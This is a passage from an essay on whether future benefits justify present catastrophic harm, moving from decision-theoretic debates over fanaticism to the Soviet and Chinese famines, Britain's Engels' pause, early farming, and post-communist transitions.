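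Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, accepts that this is bizarre but shows that fanatics have the same problem. The example uses two separate St Petersburg gambles, X and Y, with Y's prizes slightly larger. Y is clearly better than X. But any prize Y yields will be finite, and X, before it is played, is worth more than any finite prize. So a fanatic knows that once she learned Y's result, whatever it was, she would no longer think Y better than X. The principle behind Wilkinson's argument, combined with an uncontroversial assumption about risk, therefore implies that fanaticism is false.

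Russell finds a similar conflict in an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that relies on distant galaxies being irrelevant. Suppose lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but every prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. If what happens far away never matters, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. Russell links X and Y to W with an extra coin toss. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. Together, X and Y always create as many lives as the two copies of W, so the two copies can't be better.

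Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Some weaker versions of the same principles support it, and he thinks every consistent position is strange. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) argues that the premises of an argument of this kind survive Russell's objection. But a theory that rests on such contested principles is a poor reason to let 8 billion people die.

### Ways to refuse the bet

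The most direct way to refuse is to ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton has recently defended it. As Wilkinson reports, Monton points out that maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, whereas people live only once and briefly. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns the whole world, where countless people make separate choices, so that even very long shots eventually pay off. That is a reasonable answer about charitable donations. It is much less convincing about a catastrophe that kills everyone, because humanity could make that bet only once and would need about a trillion attempts to expect one success. (Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would be little comfort on Earth.)

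A rule that ignores every outcome below a probability cut-off does not work, because any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail, and the rule could end up ignoring all of them. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider "tail discounting", which sets aside only the best and worst results of each option, up to some small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. This rejects the planner's bet, but it still treats a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the cut-off as no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

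The protection also disappears once the vast future has a fair chance of happening anyway. Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that most real decisions are of this kind, since people slightly change a middling probability and rarely turn zero into a tiny one. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of the vast future if the planner holds back, and the catastrophe would raise it to 50% plus one in a trillion. The vast future is not an improbable extreme here, so under tail discounting the whole increase counts and the planner should cause the deaths. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that concern for the long term can still be justified even if people ignore tiny probabilities.

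Another option is to put a ceiling on utility, the number that measures how much an outcome counts in a decision. For example, let n good lives have a utility of n / (n + 1 trillion). A trillion lives then score one half, and no number of lives ever reaches 1. Saving 8 billion people scores about 0.008, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁴ lives scores at most 0.000000000001, so the planner must refuse the gamble.

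But with this formula, the answer depends on people she can't affect. If more than about 8 × 10²¹ happy people already lived in other galaxies, her loss would shrink so much more than her possible gain that she would have to accept the bet. Russell describes a different curve, on which a fixed number of happy people elsewhere never changes the ranking. This curve works while all lives are happy, but it falls without limit if extended to miserable lives. A small enough chance of enough misery would then outweigh any finite certain loss, which is fanaticism about bad outcomes.

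Tarsney has a more general argument against rules that always prefer a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability. Suppose a woman will receive the value of one ticket drawn at random from 1,000, each worth 1,001 units. She is offered one extra unit on every ticket if she lets a single ticket lose 1,001. If she thinks a one-in-1,000 shift can never outweigh a sure gain of one unit, she will accept, and she will accept the same offer for each of the other tickets. After 1,000 rounds every ticket is worth 1,000 units, so a series of apparent improvements has left her with a certain loss of one. A rule that ignored shifts of one in a trillion would have the same defect, though it would take a trillion rounds to show.

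Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should claim only that reason doesn't require anyone to take such bets, rather than that it forbids them. In earlier work, which Russell discusses, Tarsney defended an even less demanding theory, whose only rule about risk is stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one. If the planner holds back, 8 billion people certainly live. If she takes the bet, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁴ lives, and otherwise there are fewer than 8 billion. Holding back is more likely to reach 8 billion lives and the bet is more likely to reach 10²⁴, so neither option dominates, and on this theory neither is better.

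That allows her to refuse to sacrifice everyone, but it doesn't forbid the sacrifice. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted". She could also lose the option to refuse. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument uses Tarsney's result that, with the right kind of uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe, some risky options come to dominate a safe one that they don't dominate on their own. If that happened here, the theory would require her to take the bet.

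### When the loss is certain

In most of this literature, refusing the long shot means doing a moderate amount of good, and taking it means wasting an opportunity. In Russell's opening example, a woman with a cough misses her mother's birthday because of a small chance that she has COVID and would infect her grandfather. Her sacrifice is probably unnecessary, but it is modest and guards against a disaster. If the sacrifice is a dead zone, it is itself a disaster, and its victims suffer whether or not the gamble succeeds.

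Someone who is cautious about uncertain estimates should therefore treat the two sides differently. The planner can observe the people who would die, and she knows roughly what they would lose. The gain depends on guesses about what may become possible, how many lives it could support and whether the catastrophe would help bring it about. A mistake in any of these guesses could reduce the 10²⁴ lives by many orders of magnitude, while no plausible mistake would reduce the 8 billion deaths to a few thousand. A fanatic will answer that her one-in-a-trillion estimate already allows for such mistakes. It may, but she then needs a reason to think the right figure is not one in 10¹⁵. At that probability, the expected gain would be only a billion lives, fewer than the 8 billion lost, and the bet would fail by her own standard.

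### The same chance in the other direction

So far the planner's alternative has been a world with no future people, which is unrealistic. If humanity would otherwise have some chance of a vast future, killing everyone destroys that chance. The break-even rule then requires (p − q) × 10²⁴ to exceed 8 billion, where p is the chance of the vast future after the catastrophe and q is the chance without it. If p is one in a trillion, q must be even lower. Someone who thinks 10²⁴ future lives are possible can hardly put the chance that low for people who are already alive and have a working civilisation.

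A catastrophe that leaves survivors is harder to judge. It might make possible a vast future that would not otherwise have happened, or prevent one that would have. According to the mirror objection, an act with a tiny chance of creating an enormous good may have an equally tiny chance of preventing one. Critics of Pascal's original wager made a similar point, that another god might punish the people who accepted it. In the mugging, too, another magician might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet.

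If such a catastrophe kills about 8 billion people, the chance of creating the vast future has to exceed the chance of destroying it by at least eight in a quadrillion. If the chance of creating it is one in a trillion, the chance of destroying it must be at least 0.8% smaller. Nobody can measure either chance, let alone the difference between them. Tarsney raises the possibility that history is so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an almost exactly equal chance of preventing one.

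A defender can reply that the two unknown probabilities are unlikely to agree to fourteen decimal places, and that with 10²⁴ lives at stake almost any difference between them is large enough to matter. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the two probabilities must cancel out, but it doesn't show which one is larger.

The planner might then say that she should follow her best guess, however weak. Suppose she is sure that the catastrophe changes the chance of the vast future by one in a trillion, but doesn't know whether it raises or lowers it. By her own arithmetic, she should let 8 billion people die if she is more than 50.4% confident that it raises the chance. If she is less than 49.6% confident, she should be willing to let another 8 billion die to stop the catastrophe. With a future of 10³⁰ lives, the range in which the deaths affect the decision would be a million times narrower.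 Evidence about the far future is very thin, a difficulty philosophers call cluelessness, so an afternoon's reading could move her from one side of that range to the other.

There are also reasons to think the catastrophe would do more expected harm than good. Mass death could end a civilisation's prospects in many known ways, from lost knowledge to further wars, and Baum and colleagues gave survivors without industry only about an even chance of rebuilding it. If a catastrophe cut humanity's chance of the vast future by just one in a million, the expected loss would be 10¹⁸ lives, a million times the planner's expected gain. Bostrom drew the same lesson from his enormous numbers. Russell quotes his conclusion that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Someone who takes fanaticism seriously is therefore more likely to be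 terrified of dead zones than willing to start one.

A fanatic must also consider miserable futures. Beckstead and Thomas argue that the badness of extra years of suffering doesn't seem to diminish as they add up, so a limit on how bad an outcome can be is even less plausible than a limit on how good it can be. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁴ good lives counts heavily in favor of the transition, a similar chance that it leads to 10²⁴ miserable lives must count heavily against it. The planner would have to estimate that chance too, and she has no better evidence for it than for the chance of good lives.

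These approaches don't rule out catastrophic sacrifices when a planner thinks success is likely. Suppose 8 billion deaths would create a 60% chance of a future with a trillion good lives that would otherwise be impossible. The expected gain is 600 billion lives. Tail discounting barely changes the 60%, and stochastic dominance forbids neither option. Under the utility formula above, the gamble scores 0.3 and holding back scores 0.008. Someone can therefore reject fanaticism and still accept the catastrophe, unless they recognise a constraint against it, deny that the later lives make up for the deaths, or dispute the 60%. Political leaders who have asked for such sacrifices have not presented success as a remote possibility. Mao, for example, spoke of world socialism after the war as if it were certain.

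## What came of the hardship Stalin and Mao imposed for later prosperity?

When Joseph Stalin's first Five-Year Plan began in 1928, most Soviet workers were peasants, and his planners promised to make the country an industrial power. *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* quotes the planner Grigory Fel'dman, who allowed "ten or at the maximum fifteen years" for rebuilding the whole economy, and mentions party enthusiasts who expected to pass American industrial output very quickly. In 1931 Stalin warned that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and must catch up in ten or be crushed. He had acknowledged to the party's Central Committee in July 1928 that peasants were paying "something like a tribute" to industry by selling their grain cheaply and paying high prices for manufactured goods.

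Until then, peasants had lived under Lenin's New Economic Policy (NEP) of 1921, which let them sell their crops to anyone at prices they accepted. Stalin brought back compulsory grain quotas at prices set by the state. By the early 1930s his officials had forced most peasants into collective farms and tried to ban private food markets. A campaign against the more prosperous peasants, the kulaks, struck five to six million people, including many of the best farmers. Peasants slaughtered huge numbers of their animals and harvests fell, but the state kept taking grain.

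The famine of 1932–33 followed. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from 5 million to 10.8 million, and *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) uses the midpoint of 7.9 million. Ukraine lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. When starving peasants fled to the towns, the government introduced internal passports to keep them out.

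The Soviet Union had enough food to prevent these deaths. In a 2014 draft of *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues calculate that farm output per head in 1931–33 was lower than in 1928 but still above both its late-nineteenth-century level and what people needed to survive. Stalin could have left more grain in the villages and still fed the cities, so at least part of the harm does not meet the third premise of a deferred-benefit argument, that the good requires the harm.

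Soviet industry did grow very fast. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues report in their 2012 slides, *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, that GDP per head rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940. Pig iron output rose 4.5 times, electricity 9 times and machine tools 20 times. But GDP per head in 1940 was about the same fraction of the American level as in 1913, so the country was still far from overtaking the United States.

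### What would have happened without Stalin?

Cheremukhin and his three co-authors tried to find out how much of this growth Russia would have had anyway. They built a model of an economy with two sectors, agriculture and everything else, and fitted it to Russian data for 1885–1913 and 1928–40.

In a market economy without obstacles, an extra worker would be worth as much in a factory as on a farm, because otherwise people would gain by moving. A "wedge" measures how far the real figures are from that ideal. For Tsarist Russia the average labour wedge was 11.5, which means that an extra worker was worth 11.5 times as much outside agriculture as in it. A tax of 1,050% on moving workers out of farming would have had the same effect. The wedge is the product of three parts:

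labour wedge = consumption part × production part × mobility part.

The mobility part was 1.85, because factory wages were 85% higher than farm wages. The production part, about 3.1, reflects employers who paid workers far less than their work was worth. The remaining factor, roughly 2, fits a country of poorly connected markets where many peasants ate most of what they grew. The paper checks the production part against factory records for 1913. Wages came to less than 20% of the value that factories added, when 60–70% would be normal, which implies a markup of 3 to 3.5. The paper concludes that cartels and barriers to starting a company had held Russia back much more than the village commune, which Lenin and many later historians had blamed.

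Nobody can observe a free-market wage under central planning, so for the Soviet years the model shows what obstacles would have led a market economy to the same quantities. By 1935 the production component of these obstacles had fallen to the level of a competitive economy. This fall accounts for 4.2 of the 4.4 percentage points of yearly growth per head between 1928 and 1939, and for nearly all the movement of workers out of farming. High output targets made factories hire people whom a monopolist would have turned away. But poor productivity outside agriculture reduced growth by 2.9 points a year, although defenders of a "big push" had expected massive state investment to raise productivity.

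The production part compares markups in industry with markups in farming, so it falls both when factories hire more people and when collective farms pay their members less. The model can't fully separate these two effects, and some of the measured gain may have come from paying peasants less. This complicates any attempt to separate industrial growth from the famine.

The authors then compared Stalin's economy with several alternatives. If the Tsarist economy had continued on its old trend, GDP per head in 1940 would have been only slightly lower than it was. Sergei Guriev told Broadstreet, a blog on historical political economy, that if the Tsarist economy had also got rid of its monopolies, GDP per head in 1940 would have been about 50% higher than under Stalin. Japan is another natural comparison, because before the First World War it was about as rich as Russia and had similar distortions.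 Between the wars, Japan reduced those distortions and its factories became more productive. With Japan's policies, Russia would have done much better than the Soviet Union did.

How well the Soviet economy would have done if the NEP had continued depends on how fast productivity would have grown. At 0.5% a year, the Tsarist rate, Stalin's economy starts out behind the NEP economy, catches up by the end of the 1930s and may overtake it. People would still have been better off under the NEP, because the state would have invested less and let them consume more. At 2% a year, the Japanese rate, the NEP economy easily outperforms Stalin's.

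### A loss of 24%, a gain of 16%

A 2013 working paper by the same team measured the effect of Stalin's policies on welfare against the Tsarist trend. It estimated a loss equivalent to 24% of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and a gain of 16% after 1941. An early loss followed by a gain fits the J-curve that defenders of hard transitions describe, but someone born in 1928 still had a net loss of 1%, not counting political repression.

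The later gain, however, is simulated. The 2012 version leaves out the Second World War and has productivity outside agriculture return to its Tsarist growth rate after 1941. According to the slides, the long-run gain would become a loss if that productivity had kept growing at the rate of Stalin's last pre-war years. About half the gain also came from a fall in Soviet foreign trade. World wheat prices collapsed after 1930, which would have pushed workers into industry under a Tsar as well.

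The balance also depends on discounting. The model gives each year 4% less weight than the one before, so the thirteen years from 1928 to 1940 carry about 41% of the total weight from 1928 onwards. A 24% loss over those years can therefore cancel a permanent 16% gain afterwards. If every year counted equally, as in Ord's area method, the gain would offset the loss by about 1960.

*The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2017), as published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, compares GDP per head instead of welfare. According to the 2014 draft, the team left welfare out on purpose because any welfare calculation must put a value on the lives lost. The NEP analysis also stayed in the working paper. The figures of 24%, 16% and 1% therefore come from an earlier stage of the team's work. The published result is that Soviet industrialisation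 moved workers out of farming quickly, while productivity did badly in both sectors.

The unease about the welfare figures was justified, because the model has one representative consumer, who goes hungry in 1932 and enjoys the new factories later. Nozick denied that any such social person exists. The famine supports him, since the people who starved to death in Kazakhstan did not live to benefit from the factories in the 1940s.

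### Allen's defence

The economic historian Robert Allen judges Soviet planning much more favorably. In *Farm to Factory* (2003) and its summary, *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, he argues that the Soviet Union was one of the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century, second only to Japan. By his estimates, consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Available calories rose from 2,500 a day in the late 1920s to 2,900, and life expectancy rose by three years for men and five for women. Most of the extra consumption went to peasants who moved to the cities. Real wages fell in most urban jobs, but a badly paid factory worker still consumed much more than a villager had.

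Other historians dispute the food figures. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, Davies and others criticise how Allen estimates the farm produce left for people to eat, and prefer Soviet officials' surveys of household diets. Wheatcroft used such surveys and found that calories per head fell somewhat between the wars, although mortality, apart from the famines, also fell.

Allen doesn't defend Stalin's collectivisation. He simulated Soviet GDP in 1939 under different policies, all with the same heavy investment in industry.

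| Policy | GDP in 1939, billions of 1937 roubles |
|---|---|
| Capitalist hiring, free farm market | 290.3 |
| State factories with output targets, NEP farming | 348.3 |
| State factories with output targets, collective farms | 364.6 |
| Actual figure | 344.9 |

Allen's simulation starts from 200.9 billion in 1928, and most of the growth comes from factories with generous budgets and high output targets. Collective farms add less than 5%, by driving people into the towns faster. The full simulation exceeds the real figure by nearly 6%, so the supposed benefit of collectivisation is smaller than the model's error. Collectivisation also lowers consumption per head. Allen calls it and the repression "human catastrophes that brought at most meagre economic returns". He estimates that the food supply in 1932 was 2,022 calories per head a day, barely below the 2,030 of 1929, when there was no famine.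 He too blames the deaths on how the state distributed food.

Allen and the Cheremukhin team disagree mainly about what the Tsarist economy would have done next. The team extends the trend of 1885–1913. Allen thinks that trend depended on rising wheat prices and protected industries and could not have lasted, and he expects Russia would have looked more like Latin America or India. He thinks the collapse in wheat prices would have brought stagnation, while the team, in its 2012 slides, treats it as a reason for workers to leave farming sooner. Allen also believes the villages held millions of people who produced almost nothing, so even an inefficient factory job was a gain, while the team gives more weight to the losses from that inefficiency.

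A third method gives Allen some support. Korolev, whose work Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe, estimated how Russia's growth before 1917 was related to growth in other countries, then used those countries' later growth to predict how Russia would have grown without a revolution. In this prediction, Russia grows steadily through the 1920s but generally ends up poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union actually was. The results for the 1930s vary with the details of the method.

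### Did the factories win the war?

Defenders of Stalin often say that growth rates are the wrong measure, because his factories defeated Hitler. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2013 paper, calls the heavy industry at Magnitogorsk, far from the western border, "a priceless asset" in the war. In 1927 a party congress had told planners to give the most attention to industries that would supply the country's defence, though nobody could then have known that Germany would invade in 1941.

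If this argument about the war works, it is far stronger than one about consumption. German officials planned to starve tens of millions of Soviet citizens, so a defeat might have killed many more people than the famine did. The gain would then be deaths prevented, as in Marcuse's case for revolution. But the argument supports building heavy industry, and in Allen's simulation the NEP version had the same investment strategy and only slightly less output. To justify the famine as well, a defender would have to show that the extra few per cent of GDP decided the war, and would have to subtract the recruits, livestock and loyalty that the army lost because of the famine.

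### Where the counting starts and stops

An economy's growth can look ordinary or miraculous depending on the starting year. In Russia, civil war and the revolution's economic policies cut GDP per head by 63% between 1913 and 1921, and it only returned to roughly its 1913 level in 1928.

| Starting year | GDP per head by 1940 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 1.8 times as high | 2.2% |
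| 1921 | almost 5 times as high | 8.7% |
| 1928 | 1.8 times as high | 5.0% |

The Tsarist economy had grown by 1.9% a year. Growth measured from 1913 was slightly above that trend, over a period that included a civil war and two famines. Measuring from 1921 instead credits the Bolsheviks with repairing damage they had helped to cause.

The welfare estimates have the same weakness. In the 2012 slides, a person born in 1928 loses 2.8% if Stalin's economy has to make up for the capital missing in that year, but gains 3.4% if that earlier damage is not counted against him. Either version is defensible. Stalin did not run the country during the civil war, but his party did, and a judgement on the revolution as a whole has to include the damage from that period.

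The end date matters just as much. Allen compares growth from 1928 to 1970, when the Soviet Union did better than every other country outside the group of rich economies in his data. He admits that the Soviet record looks less impressive if the period runs to 1989. Growth in GDP per head slowed from 3.4% a year in the 1950s to 0.7% in the 1980s, and the state collapsed in 1991. Allen blames the slowdown on bad decisions from the 1960s onwards, when planners spent heavily on old factories and Siberian mines after the supply of spare farm workers had run out. Central orders could change the whole economy quickly, which had helped in the 1930s but did great damage once the orders were wrong. A forecaster in 1950 who projected the existing growth rate forward would have mistaken a temporary gain for a large permanent one.

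None of these figures includes the dead. Suppose each of the 7.9 million famine victims, in a population of about 160 million, would have lived another thirty years, and a lost year of life counts the same as one person's consumption for a year. With the model's 4% discounting, the famine adds a loss of nearly 3%, which would cancel most of the 3.4% gain in the version more favourable to Stalin. Economists usually value a year of life at several times a year's consumption, and any value above about 1.2 times would eliminate the gain. Executions and deaths in the labour camps would add to the loss. Zhuravskaya and colleagues count about 11.7 million deaths from famine and repression between 1922 and 1952, excluding war deaths.

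### The Great Leap Forward

Mao knew how Soviet collectivisation had gone and tried to move faster. In the Moscow speech of 1957 he had talked of overtaking Britain within fifteen years. The next year he launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged villages into huge communes with shared kitchens and sent millions of peasants to dig canals and smelt iron in small furnaces. One slogan promised ten thousand years of happiness for three years of hard struggle. Under the break-even rule, a promised benefit that long can justify almost any three years of hardship. Three years without any value would lose 3 units, while a 1% improvement lasting ten thousand years would add 100, so the Leap would need to raise the chance of success by only 3 percentage points.

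Local officials competed to report record harvests, and those who reported honest figures risked punishment as rightists. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. Leaders who believed in such a surplus saw no danger in taking peasants away from the fields or collecting more grain for the state. The harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959 and fell again in 1960. Yet in 1959 the state took about 67 million tonnes, more than the year before, and exported more than 4 million tonnes.

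Estimates of the deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The low figure comes from official population statistics and the high one from the historian Frank Dikötter, who worked in provincial archives. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died in normal years.

Like the Soviet Union, China had enough food in total. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, 2015) explains how people starved anyway. The state set each region's quota from the harvest it expected, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quota when the real harvest came in.

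Suppose officials set grain quotas that would leave every village 80 units. Two villages of the same size each need 60 units to survive. Officials expect one to grow 150 units and the other 100, so they set quotas of 70 and 20. If both harvests are 20% below expectations, the first village grows 120 and keeps 50, while the second grows 80 and keeps 60. People starve in the village that grew more food, even though the two together grew 200 units and needed only 120.

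Meng, Qian and Yared found this pattern in the data. In the famine years, and only then, death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more food per head. Bad weather alone would have done the most harm where harvests were worst, so it is hard to explain the pattern that way. They present fixed quotas as one large cause of the deaths among several. A shortfall that could have left everyone with somewhat less food instead killed some people, because the plan could not be adjusted in response. Cheremukhin and colleagues think similar institutions probably had a similar effect in the Soviet famine.

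Mao did receive warnings. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about exaggerated reports and waste. Mao circulated the letter at a party meeting in Lushan, dismissed Peng and started a campaign against people who shared his doubts. Officials learned not to criticise the Leap, which went on, and the death rate peaked the following year. Stalin treated bad news similarly. When the 1937 census found millions fewer people than his government had forecast, he suppressed the results and had the statisticians arrested. Both cases fit Popper's warning that a planner who silences critics also silences reports of failure. This distorts any weighing of present harm against later gains, because a leader who hears only of record harvests will go on believing that success is likely, however many people have died.

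In 1961 the Chinese government retreated. It closed the communal kitchens, took less grain, imported food and sent millions of new factory workers back to the land. The Soviet government had similarly retreated after its own famine by lowering quotas and legalising peasant markets. In both countries food supplies recovered after leaders gave up part of the policy that was supposed to bring plenty.

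China's steel output passed Britain's in the mid-1970s, only a few years later than Mao had predicted, partly because British output was falling. Most Chinese people were still very poor. The rapid growth that made them richer began after 1978, when the government let households farm their own plots and sell what they grew above a quota. Peasants got back much of the control over their land and crops that they had lost in the 1950s, and farm output rose quickly. The government then opened the country to private business and foreign trade. The reformers also inherited a healthier and better-educated workforce than China had in 1949, as defenders of the Mao years can fairly point out, but this was due to clinics and schools, which did not require the communes or the famine.

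## When hard transitions ended well, did the hardship cause the gain?

The famines under Stalin and Mao are weak evidence for a deferred-benefit argument, because the later growth owed little to them. Defenders of the argument have better cases in Britain's industrialisation, the move from foraging to farming, and the end of communism in Europe. Each brought hard years for many people but eventually left later generations better off.

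### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English factory workers in 1845, when Britain had been industrialising for more than sixty years. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named the period after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, or what a wage could buy, rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

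The average wage did not fall, so this was a long stagnation rather than a dead zone. But a man who started work in 1800 would have been close to sixty before wages began to rise steadily. Some people also lost outright, which the average does not show. Handloom weavers, for example, saw their earnings collapse as power looms spread. The average also leaves out the enslaved people in the Americas who grew cotton for the mills.

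Allen's explanation helps defenders of hard transitions, because in his model stagnant wages left owners with the profits that financed growth. New inventions needed factories, machines and housing for the growing towns, and hiring more workers could do little to make up for missing capital. Capital was therefore scarce and earned high returns. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and the owners' share of national income from about 20% to over 40%. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners invested part of their profits, so investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise along with output. Allen concludes that wages rising in line with productivity were "not a viable option" before then.

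This may be the best evidence that an early hardship caused a later gain, but some of Allen's own numbers weaken it. He estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their profits, so when a pound of income moved from wages to profits, only about 20 pence went into new capital and the owners spent the rest. The investment itself needed only that fifth. Owners would have invested less without the prospect of spending some of their profits, and Britain had no easy way to collect small savings from millions of poor households. Still, the pause was partly a result of who owned and saved what, and different arrangements might have made it milder.

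Allen also ran his model without the period's population growth. Industry still grew, but the pause disappeared because the country no longer had to equip and house so many additional workers. Population growth alone was not enough to cause a pause, since wages rose after 1860 while the population was growing just as fast. But the simulation shows that industrial growth could have happened without the pause.

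Other historians doubt that workers gave up much income. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects the estimated rise in output per worker from 46% to 39%, and points out that Allen's own price index gives a wage gain of 18%. Gregory Clark puts the gain at 46.5%. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day-labourer worked. Crafts puts the gain in their series at 35%. Allen answers that Clark's price index is worse in some respects than the one it replaced, and that wage growth pauses even in Clark's data. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic series to Allen's.

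Crafts objects, more persuasively, that calculating workers' share of national income requires adjusting wages for the prices of what Britain produced, whereas living standards depend on the prices of what workers bought. Exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper, so the two sets of prices diverged. By Crafts's calculation, labour's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, while Allen has it falling to 44%. Profits did take a larger share, but at the expense of landowners. If Crafts is right, workers got richer slowly because productivity grew slowly, by only 16% in the fifty years after 1770, and not because they gave up part of their share to fund the factories.

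The population was also growing more than twice as fast as the older economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%. Compared with that outcome, industrialisation may have protected the average worker from a loss, leaving no harm for later growth to offset.

Nobody accepted the pause in wage growth for the sake of the later rise. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected real wages to stay flat under capitalism, but wages began their longest rise around the time Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto*.

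### The move to farming

Farming brought a much longer decline. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) covers the skeletons of 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe, dating from about 7100 BC to 850 AD. Hunger and disease in childhood can stunt growth, so adult height is a rough record of how children lived. Average height fell from 171 cm among foraging men to 163 cm among the first farming men, and from 157 to 152 cm among women. Women didn't regain the foragers' height until the early Middle Ages, some 6,000 years later, and men still hadn't by then.

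The decline was common elsewhere too. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, though height held steady or rose in some regions. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports that men in South Asia became about 9 cm shorter. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives the usual explanation, that early farmers faced more famine, ate a narrower range of foods and caught more infections in settled villages.

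Part of the decline probably has other causes. The foragers in the study by Macintosh and colleagues were unusually tall fishing people on the Danube. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that the height predicted from people's DNA also dropped sharply when farming reached Europe, so the early farmers were shorter partly because they had different ancestors. According to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, bodies in many regions had started to shrink before anyone farmed. But when Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues combined evidence from bones and ancient DNA in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, they still inferred poorer health among early European farmers. The decline in health seems real in many places, though its size is uncertain.

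Almost everyone who farmed bore this harm, for more than 200 generations. *From the Paleolithic to the Present* (McMahon, 2018) describes the exceptions as small elites who controlled the surplus grain and lived far better than any forager had. McMahon adds that many populations did not regain the height and life expectancy of their foraging ancestors until after the Industrial Revolution, if then.

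Unlike the Soviet famine, farming was necessary for what came later, since cities, writing and industry could hardly have developed without it. But if Ord is right that people were bound to invent farming eventually, any particular group's decision to farm at most made modern prosperity arrive a little sooner.

Nobody took up farming to bring about those later gains, either. McMahon notes that the first farmers could not foresee the future, and that some were coerced into moving to settlements while others wanted the safety of living in a larger group. Someone who planted barley did it to get through the next winter, not to trade her children's health for antibiotics. Even if she had been told about antibiotics, she could not have checked the claim, and nobody she could ever meet would have benefited.

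Whether early farming was a bad period depends partly on population ethics. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found smaller bodies but a growing population, perhaps because people's bodies put more energy into having children and less into growth. If farming made the average life a fifth worse, a population 25% larger would restore total wellbeing. On the total view, farming's benefits could therefore have outweighed its harms within centuries, long before modern medicine. On a person-affecting view, the additional farmers don't make up for anyone's poor health.

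### After communism

The governments that dismantled communism after 1989 knew hard years were coming. Adam Przeworski, from whom Wright took the "transition trough", argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that consumption would fall before it rose, even if the reforms worked. Prices would jump, and unprofitable factories would close before new firms could replace them. He expected people who lost out to turn against the reforms and perhaps stop them halfway.

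Poland freed most prices and cut subsidies at the start of 1990. Output fell by somewhat less than a fifth over two years, much more than the government had forecast, and passed its 1989 level in about 1996. Russia freed most prices in January 1992. Its output had fallen by about 40% by 1998 and did not recover until the late 2000s.

The difference in deaths was even greater. Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, and did not return to its 1990 level until about 2011. Polish men's life expectancy fell by about a year and had recovered by the mid-1990s. Tamara Men and colleagues (2003), in *Russian mortality trends for 1991–2001*, estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died in the decade from 1992 than would have died at 1991 rates.

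Researchers disagree about how many of these deaths the reforms caused. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee, 2009) linked rapid privatisation to a rise of about 13% in death rates among working-age men. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller, 2013) attributes a large share of the deaths to the end of an earlier anti-drinking campaign. The campaign had kept many heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s, and some of them died once vodka was cheap again. On that account, some of the deaths would have happened without market reform.

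Poland's output fell less than Russia's, and Poland did better afterwards. If the hardship had produced the later prosperity, the countries that suffered most should have gained most. The comparison doesn't prove that Poland's policies were the reason it did better. Poland had kept most of its farms private, got relief on its foreign debt and could expect to join the European Union, while Russia had lived under planning for much longer and lost trading partners when the Soviet Union broke up. Uzbekistan reformed very little and still lost much less output than Russia. Poland's experience does show that a country could build a market economy without a collapse on the Russian scale.

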